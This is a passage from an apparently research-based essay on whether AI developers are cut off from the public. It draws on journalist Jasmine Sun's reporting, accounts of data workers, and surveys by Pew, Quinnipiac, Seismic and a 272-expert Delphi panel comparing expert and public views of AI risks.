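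Sun asked them what advice they would give a normal 17-year-old in a randomly chosen state who gets Bs and doesn't think much about AI. Almost everyone, whether libertarian, left-wing or uninterested in politics, said they had no idea, because they expected few jobs to be left for such a person. Their answers show concern about people unlike themselves but don't show whether they know any, since someone who knows many such teenagers might answer the same way.

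Sun does think the community is cut off. When the interviewer suggested that people who live together, read the same books and go to the same parties might be growing apart from the public, she called this "a big part of it". For example, she said many San Francisco researchers look forward to a future of universal basic income and endless leisure, and don't realize how little this appeals to Americans who want to work. She also gave an explanation that depends less on friendship. For their first five years, AI companies were mainly trying to impress investors and recruit researchers, so their leaders got used to speaking to insiders.

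Off-the-record conversations encourage candor. One influential figure told Sun that he cared more about what AIs would do with each other in 1,000 years than about what happens to humans next year, a view she considers uncommon. But nobody else can check these conversations, and her sample, which includes friends, may overrepresent people who like talking to journalists. Sun, who studied sociology at Stanford, describes herself as independent of every "camp" and lists paid subscribers, the Omidyar Network and Emergent Ventures among her supporters.

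Other reporting describes the atmosphere around AI developers but offers less evidence about their contact with outsiders. Fortune's technology editor, Oreskovic (2026), in *Robot cage fights and snorting nanoparticles*, describes a San Francisco where humanoid robots fight in a former mattress showroom and billboards aimed at employers read "stop hiring humans". He finds it increasingly hard to distinguish Silicon Valley from a satire of it. But everyone in the city sees the same billboards, so they don't show how much contact developers have with other residents. According to WIRED, technology leaders have kept posting online despite the public's complaints about AI. Their posts are evidence of how they respond to critics, but people who post dismissively may still spend time with family members who work outside the industry.

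Rebecca Solnit, who has lived in San Francisco since 1980, describes a "great withdrawal" in her London Review of Books essay *In the Shadow of Silicon Valley*. She writes that people look at their phones and that many seem to flinch when a stranger speaks to them. If she is right, the city has lost some of the brief exchanges in shops and on sidewalks that a study of friendships would miss. But her evidence is her own experience, and phones have spread far beyond AI hubs.

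### The "permanent underclass"

Reporters covering the AI scene often encounter the belief that AI will automate so much work that people without a stake in it will lose their economic leverage for good and form a "permanent underclass". On this view, people can escape by owning part of an AI company before that happens. City Journal traces the phrase to an inside joke among San Francisco technology workers and quotes a meme about having a certain number of months left to escape.

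No survey shows how many people believe in a permanent underclass. Sun told 80,000 Hours that the idea is in many ways "an edgy joke" and that most people don't literally believe it. Her essay, as excerpted in New Savanna's *The coming AI-driven workplace apocalypse [We aren't ready]* (2026), also mentions people who consider the idea overblown. She found that a milder view was widespread, the "San Francisco consensus" that AI will displace large numbers of workers within a few years.

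The idea of an underclass may affect careers, even as a joke. Sun says she has had "lots and lots of conversations" with young workers who sought jobs at AI labs because they feared ending up in it. A friend of hers in a Berkeley doctoral program said about half the cohort had decided to graduate early to join labs. Sun has also seen independent writers and policy advocates leave for the labs. This could narrow developers' circles further by turning people who used to watch the labs from outside into colleagues.

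Sun accepts that some of this may be the ordinary appeal of money. How recruits want to be paid could help distinguish the two motives, because a person who fears falling into the underclass has a reason to prefer stock in an AI company to the same value in cash, while a person who only wants to be richer has no special reason to. Yet even someone who sincerely holds that fear would know about ordinary workers' troubles and be trying to buy a way out of them, which is closer to the insulation Rushkoff describes than to ignorance.

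### Data workers

Data workers are the outsiders who do the most direct work for AI developers. They label text and images, rate models' answers and review disturbing material so that software can learn to filter it. Their conditions vary widely. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an article in Time magazine, describes people in Kenya who read descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech to help OpenAI build a filter. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour from their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, which OpenAI had agreed to pay $12.50 an hour for the work. One worker described recurring visions after reading a graphic passage. OpenAI told Time that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support.

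This arrangement gave OpenAI the labels without requiring its researchers to meet the workers who produced them. A worker with a complaint would normally take it to a manager at Sama, who had an interest in keeping the contract. Content moderators for social media companies often work for outsourcing firms too, which similarly separates them from the people who design the systems.

Some researchers do talk to the people who label their data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors came mostly from the United States and Southeast Asia, and researchers answered their questions in a shared chat room. But the researchers had screened applicants partly by how closely their judgments matched the researchers'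 own. This probably made the labels more consistent, but it also made the contractors less likely to offer views the researchers didn't already hold.

Labs now also pay higher earners, such as doctors, lawyers and programmers, to write and grade difficult answers, often through intermediaries. Some data work takes place on San Francisco's sidewalks, where, according to Oreskovic, one company is reportedly offering $20 an hour to people who "walk" robot dogs and teach them to navigate the streets. No one has counted how often researchers speak to any of these workers.

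### Neighbors of data centers

Researchers have much less reason to meet people who live near data centers, because they can use one several states away without visiting it. Residents are more likely to deal with a construction firm, a utility, a company's real estate staff or their own county officials. A complaint about noise or electricity bills has to go through several organizations before it reaches anyone who works on the model, and none of them has much reason to pass it on.

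Sun told 80,000 Hours that she thinks some of the protests against data centers happen because ordinary people don't know anyone at an AI lab or in AI policy, and protesting is one of the few ways they feel they can have influence. Some have also used the ballot. She sympathizes with their anger but thinks legislating on data centers' water use would misdirect effort. Residents whose town depends on a strained reservoir might disagree, and researchers who met them could hear their reasons.

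The public has little contact with the labs partly because the labs employ so few people. If each of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees knew 600 people in the United States, with no overlap, together they would know about 3.2 million people, less than 1 percent of the population. Most Americans would not know an Anthropic employee even if the staff were unusually sociable, so the fact that most have never met an AI researcher is not evidence that AI researchers are insulated.

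### Workers whose jobs are exposed

Programmers are among the people whose work AI can already do, and AI developers know many of them well. Many developers have friends who have lost technology jobs, and some worry about their own. Developers are less likely to know the clerks and call-center workers who face the same pressure with smaller savings. Having many anxious programmers as friends may give developers a vivid sense of job loss but mislead them about how easily other people could cope with it.

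According to Sun, most twentieth-century factories that mechanized had unions, whose leaders met with the people bringing in the machines and bargained for safer jobs and a share of the gains. Most white-collar workers today have no union, so when an employer decides to replace them with AI, they have nobody to negotiate for them with the employer, let alone with the lab that built the model.

Even a strong union may not reach AI developers. The Writers Guild of America won limits on the use of AI in 2023, but it bargained with film and television studios, which buy or license AI tools and do not build frontier models. There are some direct links, such as the partnership Microsoft and the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, announced in December 2023, which was meant to bring workers' views into AI development. Sun also found, on two trips to Washington in early 2026, that labor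 groups, social conservatives and environmentalists had recently begun to organize around AI. These groups mostly meet politicians and their staff, so developers may hear about exposed workers mainly as a political problem.

### Users and feedback data

AI companies can reply that they hear from more people than almost any other industry does. Users of every income ask chatbots about rent, illness, homework and work, and they rate answers, complain and cancel subscriptions. A product team that studies this material may learn more about people's daily difficulties than a lawyer or surgeon learns socially. This is a serious objection to the idea that developers are simply ignorant of how others live.

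AI users are an uneven sample of the public. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), Handa, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic classified conversations with Claude, the company's model, by the kind of work involved. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 37 percent, though only about 3 percent of American workers have jobs in that category. The balance has probably shifted as more people have taken up AI, but heavy users still generate more data than occasional ones.

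Some of the people AI affects don't use it. When an employer's software rejects a job applicant, the employer is the customer, and the applicant has no way to rate the decision. Sun says that many people encounter AI mainly as low-quality online content, harder job searches, or children who cheat on their homework. When a child cheats, the data include the satisfied student but not the parent. Complete records might correct a developer's mistaken belief, but they wouldn't give developers regular contact with the people affected or let those people ask questions.

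### Immigrant staff and family ties

Families may be a better source of outside contact, especially in a workforce with so many immigrants. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* examined researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those working at American institutions, 38 percent earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. People who grew up in Chengdu or Chennai usually have relatives who live very differently from their colleagues in San Francisco.

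Sun, a reporter rather than a developer, has an aunt who works at a state-owned company in China. The aunt told her that a chatbot could probably do the work of two employees there, but that the company had promised not to lay anyone off because of AI. That one conversation gave Sun a worker's view of automation under very different rules. A Chinese-born researcher at a lab could easily hear the same thing on a weekly call home.

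These ties do not necessarily cross class lines, since many immigrant researchers come from educated families and attended selective universities. Old school friends, whom people choose more freely than siblings or cousins, are also a less dependable source of contact than they seem. Chetty and his colleagues found that high school friends differ in family income more often than adult friends differ in their own status. But children who befriend each other tend to follow similar paths, so an engineer's closest friends from a mixed high school may well have become engineers, doctors or lawyers.

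## Do people inside and outside the AI industry worry about different risks?

Narrow social circles matter for AI policy only if people inside them hold different beliefs from people outside. Surveys find that AI experts expect much more good from the technology than the public does. But the two groups worry about many of the same dangers, and their largest disagreement about risk is over job losses. The surveys cover AI experts in general, many of whom neither work at frontier labs nor live in AI hubs.

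### Pew's survey of experts and the public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the two groups most directly. For the report, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States in 2024. The adults came from a panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses, and Pew weighted their answers to match the population. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 conferences on subjects ranging from technical research to business, policy and ethics.

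| Respondents who… | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| are more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
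| are extremely or very concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| are extremely or very concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| are extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| are extremely or very concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |
| worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | about 60% |

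Some of the public's low scores reflect uncertainty rather than pessimism. When asked how AI would affect them personally, a third of adults were unsure. Another 43 percent expected harm, compared with 15 percent of experts.

Seventy-three percent of experts but 23 percent of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. The two groups disagreed less about some occupations, and experts were sometimes the more pessimistic. About three-quarters of both groups expected fewer jobs for cashiers, and about half or more expected fewer for journalists, factory workers and software engineers. Experts were almost twice as likely as the public to expect losses among truck drivers (62 to 33 percent), while the public was more likely to expect them among musicians, teachers and doctors. Experts therefore expect AI to eliminate some working-class jobs, but they are less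 likely than the public to expect fewer jobs overall.

Of the four concerns in the table, both groups worried most about inaccurate information. The public was about equally worried about the other three, at 55 to 57 percent. Experts' levels of concern about those three varied more, with job loss 30 points below bias. Insulation could explain this pattern, since bias and misinformation are familiar topics at AI conferences and people with scarce skills have less experience of unemployment. Experts could also have good reasons to expect new jobs to replace old ones.

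The agreement on regulation is harder to reconcile with the claim of insulation. Majorities of both groups worried that the government would do too little, and 62 percent of the public and 53 percent of experts had little or no confidence that it would regulate AI effectively. However, the first question did not specify any rules, so a researcher who wants licenses for frontier models and a tenant who wants limits on screening software would both choose "too little". The experts' answers are also not evidence of what company founders think, since founders may have more to lose from a strict law.

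Experts also disagreed with each other. Sixty percent of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. These results represent only the experts who replied. Pew did not weight their answers because nobody has reliable figures on the make-up of the whole field. Too few Black or Hispanic experts replied for Pew to report their views separately.

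### Polls from 2025 and 2026

Americans have become more pessimistic about AI since Pew's survey. In Quinnipiac University's national poll *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), 55 percent of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 percent in April 2025. Seven in ten expected it to reduce the number of jobs, and the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. Pew's expert figures are from 2024, and experts may also have changed their views since then, so the current size of the gap is uncertain.

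Optimism about AI also rises with income outside the AI industry. In the April 2025 poll, Quinnipiac University (2025) found that 60 percent of people in households earning over $200,000 expected more good than harm, while lower-income Americans tended to see AI as a threat. A well-paid surgeon in Atlanta who knows no engineers may therefore think about AI much as an engineer in San Francisco does. Across all incomes, about two-thirds of respondents opposed using AI to screen loan and job applications.

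Workers can be pessimistic about AI without expecting to lose their jobs. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) covers an Ipsos survey of American workers, using results from the Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive advocacy group. Only 12 percent of Black workers and 4 percent of white workers expected AI to replace their job. Many more expected to keep their job but see it get worse, and questions about the number of jobs would miss that worry. Among unemployed respondents, 41 percent said AI had already had a negative effect on their field.

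Outside the United States, opinion is more mixed. In Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* (2025), a median of 34 percent of people across 25 countries were more concerned than excited, 16 percent were more excited than concerned, and 42 percent were equally concerned and excited. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reports that, on average across 30 countries, 52 percent of people were excited about products that use AI and 53 percent were nervous about them. These shares add up to more than 100 percent, so some people must be both. A survey that makes people choose between excitement and concern misses this overlap and can make two groups with similar mixed feelings look opposed.

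AI may also have risen on the public's list of problems. GZERO Media (2026) reported on a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Nigeria, India and Brazil, by the research firm Public First. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. A year earlier, people in a five-country survey by the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for public attention to AI's risks, had ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The two polls differed in countries and questions, so they are only weak evidence of a change.

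### Where the public ranks extinction

The Seismic Foundation also tested which messages would make people act. The results are the source of a common claim that ordinary people care least about existential risk, though the test did not measure how worried people are. Transformer's article *The AI safety movement needs normies*, for example, reports that existential risk is last on the public's list of AI concerns "across every demographic".

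*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes both a survey of concerns about AI and a message test. The survey, conducted in June 2025, covered about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Sixty percent worried about AI's effect on human relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. The message test, conducted in October 2025 with 1,063 Americans, used 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

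Each person in the test saw 15 sets of four messages. From each set, they chose the message most likely and the one least likely to make them act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Based on these choices, messages about jobs and children scored highest, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second to last of the six themes in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

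This method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at separating messages that people would otherwise all rate as important. But it only produces relative scores, so one theme has to come last even if all six alarm people. A person could also be frightened of extinction but think a petition against it is pointless. With only three messages per theme, the wording of one can shift the theme's average. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the average for the mental health theme. Trippenbach and colleagues report, however, that themes mattered more than messaging tactics overall.

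Their paper also has evidence that many people worry about severe risks. They write that in various polls around 60 percent of the public say they worry about losing control of AI, about the same share as worried about relationships and jobs in the June survey. They also write that both the public and experts consider catastrophe unlikely. These findings are compatible because a person can reasonably worry about an unlikely disaster if it would be bad enough.

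Surveys that use other methods rank the risks differently. In Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI*, Americans rated 16 concerns in October 2025. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, and the rest were close together. Authoritarian control is hard to classify as either a present harm or a remote one, because governments already use AI for surveillance but a permanent dictatorship would count as an existential catastrophe. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), which draws on polling of over 10,000 Americans, the main reasons people gave in their own words for thinking AI unsafe were inaccurate information, misuse by bad actors, and too little control and regulation. Open questions like this favor dangers that people have seen or read about, while a list prompts them to consider dangers they would not have thought of.

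The difference is clearer over biological risks. *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people in the five countries Seismic surveyed expected AI's greatest benefits in "biosecurity and pandemic prevention", while specialists warned that AI could help someone design a dangerous virus. High earners were even more hopeful. But a commenter objected that the category combines protection from engineered viruses with help in the next ordinary pandemic, and that most people probably had the second in mind. People can expect AI to speed up vaccine development and still fear its use in weapons.

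### The 272-expert Delphi study

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in 37 countries to assess 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions.

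For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). The researchers averaged the results. These five risks had the highest expected severity if governments and companies add no further protections:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
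| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are AI abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or the system's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or countries racing one another and releasing unsafe systems. The five averages are so close that their order means little.

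In this study, "catastrophe" included more than a million deaths, a financial loss of over $100 billion, and an intangible harm such as the global loss of privacy. A very costly series of cyberattacks would qualify without threatening humanity's survival, so the percentages are not estimates of the chance of extinction. They are also not estimates of the chance that at least one of these catastrophes happens, because the study did not include that question.

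The results suggest that AI experts worry about social and environmental harms as well as rogue machines. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues its own goals at about 17 percent, lower than for weapons or power centralization. That chance fell to 9 percent when they assumed that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective precautions. Even then, five risks stayed above 10 percent, including environmental harm (12 percent) and inequality and unemployment (11 percent).

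The ranking changed when the researchers asked all the experts to choose the three risks from the whole list that concerned them most. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (27 percent of experts), power centralization (24 percent), and large-scale disinformation and influence (22 percent). Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 20th by severity but eighth among these top concerns. Experts had rated severity only for risks in their own fields, so some of the change may come from people choosing risks they knew less about. It may also reflect harms that the severity scale measured poorly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

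The experts judged that the people most vulnerable to AI's risks are not the ones most responsible for dealing with them. On five-point scales, AI users and other affected people had median vulnerability scores of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, but affected people scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose AI scored 3 or 4 for vulnerability and 4 or 5 for responsibility. Governments and regulators also scored 4 or 5 for responsibility. Companies that supply computing power and data were the least vulnerable, usually scoring 2. This resembles insulation in Rushkoff's sense.

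Saeri and colleagues point out that the same separation exists in aviation and medicine, where passengers and patients bear the risk and engineers, manufacturers and regulators have to prevent it. Safety standards, enforcement and lawsuits give those industries a reason to protect people they will never meet. The researchers think comparable arrangements for AI are weak or absent. If they are right, better laws could partly make up for developers' lack of contact with the public.

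The panel has several biases. Some experts nominated themselves, and only 20 percent of the 826 people invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey, so it probably attracted people who were already worried. Experts also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. Of those who gave a region, 79 percent were from North America or Europe and only two people were from Africa. Nine of the 227 who gave an employer (4 percent) worked for frontier labs. The study is therefore mainly evidence about Western researchers who specialize in AI risk, and provides very little evidence about the people who build the models.

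AI researchers in general seem less worried about existential threats from AI than those who study its risks. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI*, reports on a University College London survey of over 4,000 AI researchers, which suggests that they mostly don't worry about such threats. A reporter could therefore present "AI experts" as alarmed or relaxed, depending on which group they quote.

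### European experts and African governments

People who work on AI policy in Europe have some of the same priorities. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports on a two-round Policy Delphi from mid-2024, a version of the Delphi method designed to bring out disagreements rather than reach a consensus. Of the 203 policymakers, academics, think-tank staff and industry representatives invited, 29 took part. Asked about risks to democratic societies, 55 percent were especially concerned about the concentration of power, 46 percent about disinformation, 41 percent about algorithmic discrimination and 32 percent about economic disruption.

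With 22 people in that round, those shares come to 12, 10, 9 and 7 people, so one different answer could have changed the order. The question also favored some risks over others, since an expert who feared a pandemic started with AI's help might not describe it as a risk to democracy. But several participants wrote that near- and medium-term social harms concerned them more than existential risk, and only 18 percent expected AI's risks to be extreme within two decades. Only two people from industry answered the first round and one the second. The participants were still specialists with professional access to policymaking, so they can't represent the European public.

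Both the European experts and the 272-expert panel placed power and disinformation near the top of their concerns. Many members of the public have similar worries. In a survey of more than 1,400 Californians, reported by Futurism, 59 percent thought AI would mostly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations. This concern doesn't fit clearly into a division of all AI risks into present harms and extinction, even though people in very different positions share it.

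African governments mostly talk about AI as an opportunity. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten African countries and the African Union, published between 2023 and 2026, along with the national AI strategies of 13 countries. They gave all 13 strategies the highest rating for emphasis on economic development, but rated six, including those of Egypt and Senegal, "low" for attention to safety. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, expressed the fear of missing out when he said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI".

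When these governments did discuss risks, they mostly focused on disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and job losses. Iluobe and Selvan found little about the concentration of power or about highly capable systems that escape human control. They suggest that near-term harms are easier to turn into policy because they have identifiable victims and fit existing laws. Morocco, however, put unusual emphasis on the risks of advanced AI, and Kenya's strategy discussed the power of technology platforms and "data colonialism", in which foreign companies profit from a country's data.

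This gives only limited support to critics who say that people far from the AI hubs care more about present harms, because the documents record what governments want to present to investors, donors and voters. A minister in Nairobi may also be as distant from a content moderator there as an engineer in San Francisco is. Iluobe and Selvan argue that African governments should pay more attention to long-term risks, and they thank people at a 2026 effective altruism conference for inspiring further thoughts. Someone who thought electricity and hospitals more urgent could read the same documents as evidence of sensible priorities.

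### Women are more worried than men

Women are warier of AI than men, and the difference is larger among experts than among the public. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 63 percent of male experts and 36 percent of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States. Among the public, 22 percent of men and 12 percent of women did. Male experts were also more likely to be more excited than concerned about AI (53 percent, versus 30 percent of female experts) and to expect it to benefit them personally (81 percent versus 64 percent).

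These figures imply that about three-quarters of the experts were men, since 0.74 × 63 + 0.26 × 36 is about 56, the overall percentage for experts. If half the experts had been women, about 50 percent would have expected a positive effect, still almost three times the public's 17 percent. The shortage of women therefore accounts for only about 6 points of the 39-point gap between experts and the public. It may have more effect on which problems experts study or how they design their systems. Three-quarters of the experts told Pew that designers took men's views into account at least somewhat well, but only 44 percent said the same of women's views.

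The same difference appears in other countries. Women were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited in Pew Research Center's 25-country survey. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reports that women are 2.2 times more concerned than men, though the press release doesn't include the percentages behind this ratio.

Women may have more to lose from AI. Capita's *Parents fear AI but the risk to families is not evenly distributed* cites International Labour Organization figures showing that nearly 10 percent of women's jobs in high-income countries face the highest risk of automation, compared with 3.5 percent of men's, largely because many women work in clerical and administrative roles. That could explain some of the difference among the public, but it is less convincing for female AI experts, who don't do those jobs.

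*Women Worry, Men Adopt* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) examined how worry about AI relates to its use, drawing on British government surveys from 2023 and 2024 with 9,172 respondents in total. About 21 percent of men and 16 percent of women used generative AI at least weekly for personal purposes. The gap between men and women was wider among people who worried about AI's effects on society, especially on mental health and the environment, and it exceeded 45 points among some young, digitally skilled people with many such worries. Perceived risk to society also predicted use better for women than for men.

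Stephany and Duszynski consider women's hesitation a reasonable response to real harms and reject men's lower concern as the standard. The surveys sampled different people each year, so they cannot show whether worry keeps people from using AI or using AI reduces worry. If use reduces worry, the people who use AI most, including its developers, would tend to become less worried than the public. Civiqs found that daily users had very positive opinions of AI, but people who already liked it may have used it more.

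### Experts and residents of AI hubs

None of these surveys separates the residents of AI hubs from everyone else. Pew's experts could live anywhere in the United States, and the people who write conference papers include professors in Indiana and hospital researchers in Texas. The Delphi study had participants in 37 countries. A gap between experts and the public could therefore exist even if San Francisco had no influence on anyone's views.

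AI experts and San Francisco insiders seem to have different expectations about jobs, which is a good reason not to use experts' views as a proxy for insiders' views. In Pew's 2024 survey, only 39 percent of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years. Jasmine Sun, by contrast, reported a "San Francisco consensus" that AI would displace large numbers of workers within a few years. If Sun is right, insiders there are closer to the public than to other experts on jobs, or may be even more pessimistic than the public. Timing could explain part of the difference, since AI became much more capable between the survey and Sun's interviews.

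The Californian survey covers people closer to an AI hub, but it probably includes too few AI workers to show what they think. In the state with the largest AI industry, 55 percent of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI and 70 percent wanted strong laws, so living in the same state as the industry doesn't make most people enthusiastic. About a fifth of Californians live in the Bay Area, so if the sample matched the population, roughly 270 respondents would live there. Based on CBRE's count of Bay Area AI workers, only four or five of those 270 would work in AI.

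A larger survey could at least compare places. The Shorenstein Center's *AI across America* (2025) reports AI use and attitudes by state from a poll of nearly 21,000 Americans. The San Francisco and San Jose metropolitan areas have about 2 percent of the country's population, so a sample that size should include around 400 of their residents, enough for a rough comparison with people elsewhere. But it would include only about eight Bay Area AI workers. Researchers would have to survey these workers directly to find out what they worry about, and ask the same questions of their neighbors and of AI workers in other cities.

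## Is insulation the reason their views differ?

A survey of AI workers and their neighbors could measure how far their views differ, but not explain why. The cause could be insulation, but it could also be selection into AI work, financial interest or better knowledge of AI.

More than one of these causes could be involved, and they need different remedies. Introducing engineers to call-center workers might correct a mistake caused by insulation, but it would probably do little to change a belief that comes from owning stock.

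### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Why insiders would differ | What researchers should find if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Insulation | They rarely meet people who live differently | Views shift after people join, and shift less among those with many outside ties |
| Selection | People with certain views are more likely to join and stay | Recruits differ from their classmates before they start work and change little afterward |
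| Financial interest | They profit if others accept the view | Views follow the size of a person's stake and differ most on questions that affect its value |
| Knowledge | They understand AI better | Outsiders who learn the same facts move toward insiders' views, and insiders make better forecasts |

A single finding often fits several explanations. In Pew's survey, for example, AI experts at private companies trusted companies more than experts at universities did. Both groups know a lot about AI, so knowledge probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Company employees have more money at stake, people who distrust companies may avoid working for them, and colleagues may persuade each other that their employer is responsible.

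Insiders can also be both knowledgeable and insulated. A forecast of how many clerks will lose their jobs depends partly on what AI can do and partly on how offices work and what other jobs clerks can get. A lab researcher may know more than almost anyone about AI's abilities but less about clerks' work and job prospects than the staff of a temp agency.

### How selection can imitate insulation

Suppose 10,000 people graduate in computer science in one year, and 3,000 of them expect AI to do mostly good. AI labs hire 100 of the graduates. The table shows two hypothetical ways the labs could end up with 60 optimists among those 100.

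| Invented figures | Selection only | Insulation only |
|---|---|---|
| Optimists hired | 60 | 30 |
| Other graduates hired | 40 | 70 |
| Hires who become optimists at work | 0 | 30 |
| Optimists in the labs a year later | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Optimists among graduates elsewhere | 2,940 of 9,900 (30%) | 2,970 of 9,900 (30%) |

In both cases, a survey taken a year later would find 60 percent optimists inside the labs and 30 percent outside. For selection alone to produce that gap, optimists would have to be 3.5 times as likely as other graduates to join a lab (2 percent of them, compared with 0.57 percent). That seems plausible, because a person who expects a technology to do harm has a reason not to build it. The same arithmetic applies to fear of extinction if people who already fear it look for jobs in AI safety. The gap could widen further if the employees who leave a lab are the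 ones who have lost faith in it.

On the day the graduates start work, 60 percent of the hires are optimists under selection, but only 30 percent are under insulation. A change of location would also affect the two cases differently. If selection were the only cause, a lab that moved from San Francisco to Columbus, Ohio, would still attract the same kind of applicant and end up with much the same opinions.

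### The survey of technology founders

The most useful test so far covers technology founders in general and predates the current AI boom. In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) argued that people in an industry share political views partly because the industry attracts people with certain values. To test this, in February 2017 they contacted 4,245 founders and chief executives listed in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They received 691 responses (16 percent) and excluded 88 from people who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States. Most respondents were millionaires, and their companies had raised more than $19.6 billion.

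In the same week, the researchers put the same questions to 1,152 campaign donors, including many of the largest, and 1,636 members of the public. One question offered four combinations of regulation and redistribution (taxing the wealthy to pay for social programs).

| Percent choosing each combination | Regulate tightly, redistribute | Don't regulate tightly, redistribute | Regulate tightly, don't redistribute | Neither |
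|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 18 | 60 | 3 | 19 |
| Democratic donors | 63 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Republican donors | 3 | 21 | 2 | 75 |
| Democrats (public) | 54 | 36 | 6 | 4 |
| Republicans (public) | 29 | 35 | 9 | 27 |
| Millionaires (public) | 32 | 30 | 9 | 29 |

The founders were the only group in which a majority (60.1 percent) wanted redistribution without tight regulation. Eighty-two percent supported universal health care even if it meant higher taxes, and 83 percent supported higher taxes on people earning over $1 million a year. But 82 percent thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 74 percent wanted labor unions to have less influence, compared with 33 percent of ordinary Democrats.

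These results only partly match the technolibertarianism that Borsook described in the 1990s. Fewer than a quarter of founders said they would like to live in a society where the government provides only defense and policing, compared with 44 percent of ordinary Democrats. The founders also seem to want to help poorer people through taxes and public programs rather than by giving workers more power over employers. This doesn't fit the idea that rich technologists care nothing for people with less money.

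The pattern does not seem to come from wealth or location alone. It persisted when Broockman and colleagues adjusted for education, gender, age and income, and when they compared founders with other people in the same geographic areas. If living near San Francisco caused these views, founders there should have differed more from founders elsewhere than from their neighbors. This is evidence against a purely geographic version of the insulation claim, but much weaker evidence against a social version, because a founder in Austin may also spend most evenings with other founders.

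The sample has weaknesses. Five in six of the people contacted did not reply, and companies that had shut down were underrepresented, so the survey missed many founders who had experienced failure. The comparison with millionaires in the general public rests on only about 70 people.

### Uber and the florists

Founders who oppose regulation may just be protecting their businesses. To test this, Broockman and colleagues randomly divided each sample in two. They asked one half whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. If founders were defending their own industry, they should have been more lenient toward Uber, but 93 percent considered Uber's practice fair and 96 percent the florists'. Most of the public, including 61 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans, disagreed that the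 florists' practice was fair.

Another experiment was less conclusive. Respondents rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, how much they agreed that government regulation of business does more harm than good. Some saw a version about the technology industry, and others saw one about finance or pharmaceuticals. Founders agreed more strongly about technology than about finance, by 0.78 points. Democratic donors showed the same difference, which suggests that people with no technology company to defend can also think regulating technology is especially harmful. But the difference among ordinary Democrats was only half as large, at 0.39 points, so self-interest may still explain part of the founders' view. When the statement named no industry, founders and ordinary Democrats gave almost the same average answer.

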